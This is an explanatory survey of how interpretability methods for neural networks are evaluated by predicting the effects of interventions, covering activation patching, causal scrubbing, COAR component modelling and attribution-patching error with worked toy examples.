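# Intervention-prediction accuracy as a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods

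## What it means to predict an intervention

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Its methods are hard to compare because they produce very different kinds of explanation, such as a list of the parts that matter for some task or a direction in the network's internal numbers that represents honesty. Intervention-prediction accuracy is one proposed way to compare them. An intervention is a deliberate change to the network's internal state while it runs. A researcher uses an explanation to predict the effect of a particular intervention, then carries it out and measures how close the prediction was.

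### The parts of a transformer and three ways to change them

The language models discussed here are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design as, in effect, a running sum. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a hidden vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them using an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head takes information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, weights it, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feedforward block transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every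 token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

Because the contributions of heads and blocks are added together, a researcher can replace one contribution with another and let the rest of the computation continue. The term "component" covers anything that can be replaced this way: a head, a block, a whole hidden vector, or a single direction within one.

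Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the internal values. The second uses a counterfactual input, which differs from the first in a chosen respect: "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one component's value restored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers Paris, that component probably matters for producing the answer. Most results come in degrees, so Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome, and scale it:

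recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A ratio of zero means the patch did nothing, and a ratio of one means it restored the clean result completely. The ratio can fall far outside that range when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Patching can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one, which measures what the model loses instead of what it regains.

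Ablation removes a component's normal contribution, and the choice of what replaces it can change a method's scores. The simplest choice is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a constant. They instead used the average output over similar sentences, which removes whatever varies between those sentences and keeps what stays fixed. A third option is to use the component's output on a single counterfactual input, which amounts to patching from a corrupted run into a clean one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Chan and colleagues with the argument for this option, which is that zeros and averages both push the network into states that no actual text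 would produce.

Steering adds a direction to a hidden vector to push the output towards a concept. Politeness and refusal are typical targets. In the notation of *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a vector h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength.

### From a story to a forecast

A plausible story about a network is easy to produce. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. In its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron whose activity determines whether the model writes the masculine "el". If the neuron tracks the person's profession, the model has a bias, but if it tracks the person's sex, the model may have none. Both readings fit every sentence like those in the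 training data, so telling them apart requires a different kind of sentence, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

The same problem affects probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read some property off the hidden vectors. Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information is present. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model may ignore the property. Intervening is a more direct test of whether the model uses the information. If it does, altering the information should change the output in a direction that the explanation lets one state beforehand. Lee and colleagues stress that this is prediction in the scientist's sense, an expectation that can turn out wrong. Machine learning researchers use the same word for any output a model gives.

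Much of this research uses one small task, indirect object identification. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary" and the natural wrong one is "John". The logit difference is the score for Mary minus the score for John. Wang and colleagues ran over 100,000 such sentences through GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and found an average difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They explain the behavior with a circuit, a subset of the model's components, made up of 26 heads that together carry out the task. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and a group called "name movers" copies the remaining name to the output.

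An explanation like this supports forecasts of several kinds, and they are not equally demanding.

- "This change will make no difference." If the circuit gives a head no role, its value from a different sentence should do just as well. Causal scrubbing builds a whole test out of forecasts of this kind.
- "The output will become X." Suppose certain heads carry the information about which name occurs twice. Copy their values from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and the model should now answer John.
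- "The output will move by this much." Ablating a given head should lower the logit difference by, say, 0.5.
- "The text will now be about this concept." This is the usual forecast for steering, and somebody, or some other model, has to read the text and judge it.

A forecast that an intervention will have no effect can be correct by chance. Ferrando and colleagues cite early studies in which removing a significant fraction of a model's heads did little harm to its performance, so a guess of "no effect" about a randomly chosen head has a decent chance of being right. Forecasts of size are harder to get right by luck, but they require a definition of how close is close enough. Barez and colleagues offer two measures, the correlation between forecast and measured effects across inputs and the average absolute gap between them. These can disagree. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for effects that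 turn out to be 1, 2 and 3 have a perfect correlation and an average error of 1.8. That error could be acceptable for a method that is only used to rank inputs by effect, but not for one meant to predict how much will change. Madsen and colleagues instead use a tolerance, under which an attribution agrees with an intervention if the change it implied beforehand falls within a set distance of the change observed.

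An intervention-prediction score is an average over particular inputs and interventions. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) asks researchers to state both and include confidence intervals, because the score alone may reflect which cases they happened to run.

### When single effects mislead

Suppose a network's output is 1 + 3·max(a, b), where a and b are components that both have the value 1. The output is then 4. Setting only a or only b to zero leaves the output at 4, because the other component is still 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 1.

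Suppose a forecaster measures the effect of removing each component alone and adds the results. Each effect is zero, so the forecast for removing both is no change, but the output actually drops by 3, which is the two components' entire contribution. Adding also fails when the effects are measured by restoring components. With both components at zero, the output is 1, and restoring either one raises it by 3. Adding those two effects gives a forecast of 7 for restoring both, but the actual output is 4.

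This works like an OR gate, where either input is enough. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this case and the opposite one, the AND gate, where corrupting either component has a visible effect but restoring only one has none. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this asymmetry to identify OR gates, by looking for connections that researchers find when they restore values but miss when they corrupt them.

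The example also shows how a false explanation can get a perfect score. "Neither a nor b matters" correctly predicts the result of removing either one alone, so if those are the only tests, it scores as well as the correct explanation. Only removing both distinguishes the two explanations. This is why explanations should be tested on held-out interventions, meaning ones that weren't used to build or fit the explanation.

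Real transformers come fairly close to the toy case. Wang and colleagues found "backup name movers" in GPT-2 small, heads that copy the correct name to the output only after the regular name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an intact logit difference of 2.57 on its prompts, which shifts by only 0.28 when all three name movers are ablated. Ablating the three together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so adding up single ablations would predict only about half of it.

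This kind of compensation occurs in more than one task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds compensation across model sizes and families, but it is imperfect, and ablating a head usually still causes a small but noticeable change in the output. The toy example, where the measured effect is exactly zero, is therefore an extreme case. The more common risk is that an effect looks much smaller than it should.

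Better single-component measurements will not fix this in general, because Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can be indistinguishable to any score that uses only information about one component at a time in the intact model. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the backups seem to respond to the loss of the name movers specifically rather than to damage in general. The method requires someone to specify which heads to remove first.

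Researchers cannot test every combination of attention heads, which is why forecasts matter. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples, and current models are far larger. If researchers could run every intervention, they would have a table of results and little need for an explanation to predict them. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a system that intervenes on itself, fits a predictive model to the outcomes, and is scored on interventions it has not yet carried out.

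### Who wants this standard, and why

In several reviews and position papers from 2026, researchers call for agreement between predicted and observed effects. Barez and colleagues put it first among five dimensions of evaluation. The others are completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to human readers. They mainly object that methods with overlapping uses get incompatible tests. Researchers judge a circuit by how much behaviour it recovers and a steering vector by how far it shifts the output, though both can be used to steer a model. Barez and colleagues add that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over ones that are faithful to the mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if intervening on the components it names produces the predicted changes and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. It also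 calls for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, because interpretability methods have too often been compared only with each other. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family meets all three standards, and none rates higher than "maybe" on prediction.

This consensus is narrower than it looks, because Fazl Barez is an author of all three papers and Isabelle Lee of two. Madsen and colleagues reach a similar definition separately, but they work for Guide Labs, a company that trains models specifically to satisfy it. They add a useful condition, that the intervention should put the model in a state its training covered. Otherwise a failed forecast may reflect the model's odd behaviour in unfamiliar states rather than a flaw in the explanation.

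Some researchers think good scores get too much credit. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "validation is not identification". They audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its validation scores would support its causal claims. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. A common mistake is to show that changing some components changes the behaviour, and then to write as if no other components could produce it.

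The toy network illustrates their concern. Replacing max(a, b) with min(1, a + b) doesn't change the output for any combination of removals: it is still 4 with both components or either one alone, and 1 with neither. Explanations based on either formula would therefore receive identical, perfect scores, even though the mechanisms differ. Distinguishing them requires an intervention other than removal, such as setting both components to half strength, where the first formula gives 2.5 and the second still gives 4.

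## Testing whether changes an explanation calls harmless are harmless

If an explanation of a network is right, many changes to the network should do no harm. Causal scrubbing makes all of those changes at once and measures how much worse the network performs. The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by the AI safety group Redwood Research. At the time, researchers usually designed new experiments for each explanation, and judging the results took detailed knowledge of both the explanation and the network. Causal scrubbing instead derives the experiments mechanically from the explanation.

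Making the changes together catches errors that single ablations miss. In the earlier example, the network outputs 1 + 3·max(a, b), and the false explanation is that neither a nor b matters. Causal scrubbing would test this by taking both values from a randomly chosen input. If a and b are both 1 on half of the inputs and both 0 on the rest, the output would be wrong about half the time, and the explanation would fail.

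In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), one of the method's authors wrote that the team should have presented causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, so that one can then compare the prediction with the truth. The prediction is always that the network's average result will stay the same under every swap the hypothesis permits.

### Writing an explanation down as a hypothesis

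A hypothesis has three parts. The first is the network, drawn as a computational graph whose nodes are computations and whose arrows show which results feed into which. Researchers can redraw this graph in any way that keeps the output the same on every input, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms. The second is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand. The third is a mapping that matches each node of the interpretation to a different node in the network. Every arrow in the interpretation must also exist between the matching nodes of the network. Any part of the network outside the mapping is unimportant under the hypothesis.

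Redwood Research illustrates this with a small network that reads three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D computes whether at least one of these two numbers is greater than 3. Component C also feeds into D, but under this hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters.

The hypothesis does not specify how A encodes its answer. It implies only that A's values on two inputs are interchangeable if both first numbers are above 3 or neither is. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis therefore permits A to take its value from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It also permits C to take its value from a run on any input.

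### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output.

1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset. Its correct answer is the one used for scoring.
2. Look at the components that feed the output. For each one that the interpretation includes, draw a random input on which the matching interpretation node has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the components that the interpretation leaves out, draw one random input from the whole dataset and use their values on it.
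4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for its component, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds that component, until the recursion reaches the network's input.
5. Compute the output from the values collected this way, score it, and average over many reference inputs.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). At least one of its first two numbers is above 3, so D can use another input with that property, such as (2, 9, 1). That input is now the reference for everything that feeds D. Its first number is not above 3, so A can use (3, 8, 5). Its second number is above 3, so B can use (1, 4, 2). C gets a random input, say (7, 0, 6). Neither the 5 nor the 6 has any influence left, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still give the correct answer.

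Each route from input to output effectively has its own copy of the input. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* proves that every node of the interpretation still receives the same combinations of values as it normally would, with the same frequencies. Causal scrubbing is the most random (maximum-entropy) way of choosing inputs that satisfies this condition, so it breaks any statistical link that the hypothesis does not require.

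The usual result to explain is the network's average loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the correct answers. Redwood converts the loss after scrubbing into a percentage:

loss recovered = (shuffled − scrubbed) / (shuffled − original)

Here "original" is the loss of the untouched network, and "shuffled" is the loss after randomly re-pairing its outputs with the correct answers. In one experiment the original loss was 0.0003, the shuffled loss 4.30 and the scrubbed loss 0.52, so the score was (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 88%. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not change the average loss. The score can be negative or above 100%, so the appendix describes it as an aid to comparison rather than a true fraction.

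### Why the replacement values come from other inputs

Zeros and averages can cause unnatural states, and Redwood Research has another reason to avoid them. When researchers say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information about the current input that the task needs, and rarely that it could be deleted. Replacing the component's value with its value on a random other input tests this directly, because the new value is typical of the component but unrelated to the current input.

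The appendix gives two examples of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a network that estimates a quantity happens to give higher estimates when an irrelevant component is set to its average value. Mean ablation will then improve the network's performance on data where its estimates are too low and worsen it where they are too high, even though the component is irrelevant in both cases.

In the other example, training included dropout, which switches components off at random. The network normally relies on M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero therefore activates M3, which makes M2 look useless. Resampling M2, by replacing its value with one from another input, leaves it active but wrong, and performance falls. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small create the same kind of problem, although resampling isn't guaranteed to keep every backup inactive.

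### Two small models

Redwood first tried the method on a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and, counting from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Earlier manual analysis had suggested that two heads check the overall count and a third checks the running count.

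This simple hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. Plots of the heads' outputs showed that the heads responsible for the overall count also signalled "unbalanced" when a string began with a closing parenthesis. Adding that check to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. The researchers then added detail about where each head gets its information. Testing the full hypothesis used as many as 51 different inputs in a single run, and Redwood Research reports a score of 72% for it. A drop is expected, because each added detail permits more swaps and so more chances for the network to fail.

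A score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than a classifier could get by ignoring its input. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a classifier that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573, or 87% on the same scale. The scale is generous because the shuffled network is confidently wrong, which raises the loss far more than an uncertain prediction would. The researchers conceded that they should have reported this comparison. They added that the scrubbed network is as confident as the original, so its mistakes raise the loss sharply, and that rescaling its confidence should lower the loss a great deal. The scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

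The other experiment concerned induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in a text. If "Dursley" appears early in a text that now ends in "Durs", an induction head helps the model produce "ley". In the standard explanation, an earlier head marks each position with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

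An attention head uses three kinds of vector. It compares a query, which represents the information sought at the current position, with keys, and it copies values. The initial hypothesis was that queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and that keys depend only on the head that marks previous tokens.

*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tests this in a language model with two attention layers and no feedforward blocks. The researchers replaced the two induction heads' outputs with outputs from another text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and scored each hypothesis by the percentage of that 0.053 gap it recovered. The parentheses experiment used a different zero point, so its percentages are not comparable with these.

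| What the induction heads can use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The initial hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| A simple rule in place of those full outputs | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
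| The same, with exceptions for some punctuation and common words | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first row shows why a joint test is useful. Tested separately, the three parts of the hypothesis fall short by 49, 21 and 10 points, a total of 80, but tested together they fall short by 65. When the team described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original induction-heads paper, they guessed the low score roughly correctly.

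The researchers also chose to move from a hypothesis that scored 91% to one that scored 86%. The first left four heads almost entirely unexplained, while the second specified that three of them act as if they attended only to the current token. Nearly all of these hypotheses specify which routes matter but not what the information on each route means. The parentheses hypotheses tried to specify more of that meaning.

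### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can give a false hypothesis a perfect score, because it compares averages. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and gets an answer that is always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, scrubbing replaces that number at random. This lowers the answer by 2 and removes the error in a quarter of cases, raises the error to 4 in another quarter, and changes nothing in the remaining half. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

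The post recommends checking the loss on individual inputs, which would expose the problem here. It adds that errors are more likely to cancel when the network already performs badly, because a swap then has more room to improve the answer.

Scrubbing can even make a network look better than it is. In an example from the appendix, a network is asked for the value of a bit that it cannot compute. A correct guess earns 2 points in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, a wrong guess loses 1 point in an easy round and 20 in a hard one, and answering "I don't know" scores zero. The sensible policy is to guess in easy rounds and answer "I don't know" in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per round.

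One false hypothesis is that the network knows the answer in hard rounds. It treats a hard round whose answer is 1 as interchangeable with an easy round in which the network guesses 1. So in about half of the hard rounds, scrubbing replaces "I don't know" with a correct answer worth 10 points, which raises the average to about 2.6. A score that far above the original would look suspicious by itself, but the surplus could offset the loss from omitting something important elsewhere in the hypothesis.

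Something similar happened in the parentheses experiment. A version that considered each string position separately scored 77%. Splitting the information at each position into several independently sampled pieces should have made the test harder, but the score rose to 84%. The researchers concluded that the gain was spurious. Sampling the pieces separately had probably averaged out stray signals that would otherwise have made the model answer "unbalanced".

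They propose letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to change its score. In the parentheses case, the adversary would insist on sampling the pieces together, and the score would return to 77%. But two people may redraw the network's graph in incompatible ways, and the team had no general method for combining their hypotheses. They also suggest in the appendix that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, so a good score should always be open to challenge by further argument.

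Several readers asked why the method doesn't compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the original outputs. This would catch many cases of cancellation. Redwood objects that a researcher may want to explain only why a network performs well on average, and shouldn't have to account for every random fluctuation in its answers. An explanation can also match the outputs while leaving out parts of the computation. For example, if a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with a single sin(x) matches it perfectly but omits two of the three terms. That seems a fair reason not to rely on outputs alone, but comparing them is still useful for catching errors that cancel.

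### Vague hypotheses and detailed ones

The easiest way to score 100% is with a hypothesis that treats the entire network as one node that gives whatever answer the network gives. Such a hypothesis explains nothing, but it permits no damaging swaps, so scrubbing cannot lower its score.

Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, for positive x and y. The program never compares x with y directly, but causal scrubbing does not reject the hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y, because the two conditions always agree. One of the method's authors replied that a more detailed hypothesis can often separate such cases. For example, if a hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps of a sorting algorithm, scrubbing can reject it when the network uses a different algorithm.

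More detail does not help with features that always occur together in the data. If every capitalised word in a dataset is also a name, a detector for capitals and a detector for names permit the same swaps. Features that tend to occur together cause a milder version of this problem. The parentheses hypothesis scored 88% before the researchers added the check for an opening parenthesis at the start, and that score did not show that a check was missing.

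Researchers also have no agreed way to decide whether a detailed hypothesis at 72% is better than a vague one at 93%. The scores are easiest to interpret when the hypotheses are about equally detailed. *Practical Pitfalls* tested 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program adds four numbers. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of zero, equivalent orders had about the same loss, and orders that got more of the steps wrong generally had higher losses.

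For other cases, Redwood tentatively proposed giving each hypothesis a budget for how far it could restrict the random swaps. The freedom to redraw the network complicates any such rule, because the same network can be drawn with many different sets of nodes. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the posts by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach".

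### Cost and missing data

The recursion visits a node once for every route from that node to the output. A graph with ten fully connected layers of three nodes each has 59,049 routes through it. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. The researchers acknowledged this problem and had tried several times to fix it.

Even with enough computing power, a dataset may contain too few matching texts to run the test. For example, a hypothesis may imply that two texts are interchangeable if they have the same first name in three particular positions and the same surname in three others, but the dataset may contain only one text with a given combination, leaving nothing to swap it with. Continuous quantities cause the same problem because the standard algorithm requires an exact match and will not swap 0.71 for 0.72. Redwood Research experimented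 with a version that allows approximate matches, but it raised questions the team had not settled, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

### How it differs from causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing is closely related to causal abstraction, which also pairs a small, readable model with parts of a network and swaps activations between inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the theory in *Causal Abstraction* and express causal scrubbing and many other interpretability methods in its terms.

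In practice, causal scrubbing differs from interchange interventions, the usual test in causal abstraction, mainly in which outputs are compared. With interchange interventions, researchers make the same swap in the network and in the readable model, then check whether both produce the same new answer. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy, which benchmarks for locating concepts use as a score. With causal scrubbing, researchers make only swaps that should preserve the result if the explanation is right, then compare the network's outputs before and after the swaps.

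Causal scrubbing and an interchange test can therefore give opposite results. *Practical Pitfalls* describes a network that should report whether two bits differ but always returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing leaves the average error at 0.5, so it does not detect that the hypothesis is false. An interchange test that compared the network's answer with the hypothesised one would find a mismatch whenever the two bits differ, which is half the time.

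Causal scrubbing can also change the output when replacing a component's value once does not, because it gives each route its own input. Suppose a component stores a number, one later component adds that number to the output, and another subtracts it. If the stored number changes once, the effects cancel. If a hypothesis treats the two routes separately, causal scrubbing may send a different number down each, and the output changes. This is a fair test only if the hypothesis was meant to say that the routes are independent.

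Commenters on the original post asked why Redwood didn't also test changes that should alter the network's behaviour. The reply was that such changes may push the network into unfamiliar states, which could make a correct explanation fail the test. Causal scrubbing avoids some of that risk by leaving these changes out, but it therefore never tests whether an explanation can be used to predict a new answer. The swaps it permits can still produce unusual combinations of activations.

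### Scoring hypotheses and ranking methods

Causal scrubbing scores one hypothesis at a time. To rank interpretability methods with it, researchers would need a hypothesis from each method about the same behaviour of the same network, at a similar level of detail, and would need to score them all on the same data with the same zero point. In principle, the hypotheses could be about more than circuits. If a method identifies a direction in a hidden vector, for example, researchers can split the vector into that direction and the remainder, then test whether the remainder is unimportant. The original experiments compare successive hypotheses by the same team and do not compare methods.

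The scores have proved hard to interpret even for single hypotheses. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but a score well below that could mean either that the explanation missed a few details or that it was fundamentally wrong. The author suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail. *Interpretability Science*, an online essay, similarly argues that a single percentage means little without a reference distribution of expected scores.

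Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, still considers it the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But in a later comment under Redwood Research's post, he described its influence as fairly small. The method is somewhat awkward to implement, and it makes explanations look bad, though he thinks they usually are bad. The team's results for indirect object identification were also mediocre. These findings helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research within months. Another commenter thought this account undersold the method and listed successful uses on very small models, including a test in which an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

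Causal scrubbing remains a standard reference in the field. Barez and colleagues name it in November 2026 as one of two popular ways to validate causal claims about circuits, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) and Asiaee both cite it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is more critical, noting that the method depends heavily on the initial hypothesis and has trouble with correlated features. These citations don't necessarily mean that researchers use it routinely. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI agents design experiments to test their own hypotheses about components. Their instructions suggest activation patching, mean ablation and interchange interventions, but do not mention causal scrubbing.

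## Forecasting the size of unseen ablation effects

Causal scrubbing tests only the prediction that the permitted swaps leave the average result unchanged. A more literal version of the proposal treats an explanation as a function that takes a list of components to ablate and returns a predicted number. Researchers score the explanation by ablating sets of components they didn't use to build it and comparing the results with its predictions.

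### Component modelling

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, turned this idea into a formal task, which they called component modelling. For a given input, let f(C) be the network's output after a researcher ablates the set of components C. A component model is a simpler function g that estimates f(C) for any C. They wanted one that a person could read, so they chose a sum:

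g(C) = b + the sum of wᵢ over every component i that is not in C

Each component has one score, wᵢ, and ablating it is predicted to lower the output by that amount, regardless of which other components are ablated. The predicted effect of ablating several components is therefore the sum of their scores. Networks contain many interactions between components that a sum cannot express. Shah and colleagues acknowledged this and tested the sum's accuracy by experiment.

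COAR (component attribution via regression) ablates many random sets of components, one set at a time, and records the output each time. It then uses linear regression to find the component scores that minimise the squared error over all the recorded outputs.

One test used ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors. The researchers made 100,000 ablations, each setting the weights of a random 5% of the filters (1,136) to zero. They measured the output as the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any wrong class. They then drew new random sets of filters and, for each image, computed the correlation between forecast and measured outputs. The correlation averaged 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the best alternative.

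All the test sets in this comparison were the same size, so no method could improve its score by predicting that removing more filters does more harm. Each method had to predict which thousand or so filters mattered for a particular image. Still, a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

Shah and colleagues fitted the scores for a smaller classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, to ablations of 10% of the filters and also tested them on larger ablations. The correlation fell from 0.74 at 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. The decline is gentle, but 15% is not far from 10%. They also reported predictive scores for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2, and used the scores from their image models to choose edits to those image models.

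### Why single effects forecast worse

Two of the alternatives to COAR resemble ways of patching a network. Leave-one-out, the best alternative on ResNet-50, ablates each component by itself and adds up the effects, as one might do with activation patching. Gradient-times-parameter estimates each of those effects from a gradient, as attribution patching does. But Shah and colleagues changed the network's weights rather than its activations and measured a different output, so their result is only indirect evidence about patching in language models.

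The earlier toy network shows how regression can do better than leave-one-out. Its output, 1 + 3·max(a, b), stays at 4 unless both components are removed, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero and always forecasts 4. The regression fits a sum to all four cases (nothing removed, a removed, b removed, both removed), whose outputs are 4, 4, 4 and 1. It gives each component a score of 1.5 because it averages that component's effect over cases where the other is present and cases where it is missing. Its forecasts are 4.75, 3.25, 3.25 and 1.75. Each is off by 0.75, but together they correlate at about 0.82 with the true outputs.

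A COAR score is an average effect in a damaged network, and it depends on the kind of ablation used. Shah and colleagues obtained accurate forecasts with zeroing and with other kinds of ablation, but the scores must be refitted for each kind.

The regression must also be refitted for each input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a way to avoid this for ablations of the input text. The researchers use the results of a small number of random ablations to train a function that computes scores from the model's attention weights. They aim to forecast ablations on examples the function has not seen.

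### Forecasts from a gradient

Attribution patching needs far fewer runs than patching each component separately. A single backward pass through the network gives a gradient for every component, which is the rate at which the output changes as that component's value changes. The forecast for a patch is the gradient multiplied by the change in the component's value. This assumes that the output changes linearly with the value, so the forecast is inaccurate when the relationship is nonlinear.

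Suppose the output is a², and a patch raises a from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2 and the change is 2, so attribution patching forecasts an effect of 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the general error as

actual effect − forecast = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the component's value and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. In the example the first term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the remainder is zero, so adding the term makes the forecast exact.

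Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component, rather than from the component itself. For individual neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the forecast with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

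They propose computing the ratio of the missing term to the original forecast. If the ratio is well below 1, the forecast is probably sound. If it is about 1, as in the a² example, the error may be as large as the forecast itself, and the component needs the correction. Even the corrected forecast can overshoot when a patch changes a value by a large amount, so they divide the change into steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

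These forecasts cover one component at a time. Patching several components together adds a term for every pair, and Zhang and Wang leave those terms out because calculating them all would take too much compute. The correction would therefore not help with the toy network above.

### Mechanistic Tomography

In August 2026 Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, put these methods into a single equation:

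y = Ax + w

Each row of A lists how far the researcher pushed each component in one intervention. The unknown x contains the components' individual effects, and y contains the measured changes in output per unit of intervention. If an intervention pushes only heads 2 and 5, with equal strength, its result should be proportional to x₂ + x₅. The researcher can't determine either effect from that measurement alone, but can solve for both after measuring enough different combinations. Activation patching is the special case where each row contains one component. COAR has a similar structure, with many components in each row.

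The residual w is whatever the sum does not capture. Erramilli attributes it to the network's nonlinear response, sampling error, and a poor choice of components or directions to describe the network with. The nonlinear part grows with the size of the intervention. But very small interventions magnify any error in the measured output, because y is the change per unit of intervention and calculating it means dividing by a very small number.

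An existing map of effects may only need rescaling, which is worth checking before looking for a better map. Erramilli tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes driven by an unobserved state. At the larger of two intervention sizes, the network's response levelled off and attribution patching overestimated the effects. Its held-out R², the share of variation in the measured effects that the forecasts account for, was 0.818. Multiplying every forecast by one fitted number raised this to 0.960, and estimating the effects afresh from joint interventions gave only slightly more, 0.969. Fitting the multiplier on just eight measured interventions gave 0.948. At the smaller size, where there was less to correct, rescaling raised R² from 0.943 to 0.963.

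Correlation is not affected by this kind of error in scale, so the measure Shah and colleagues used would have shown neither the overestimate nor the improvement.

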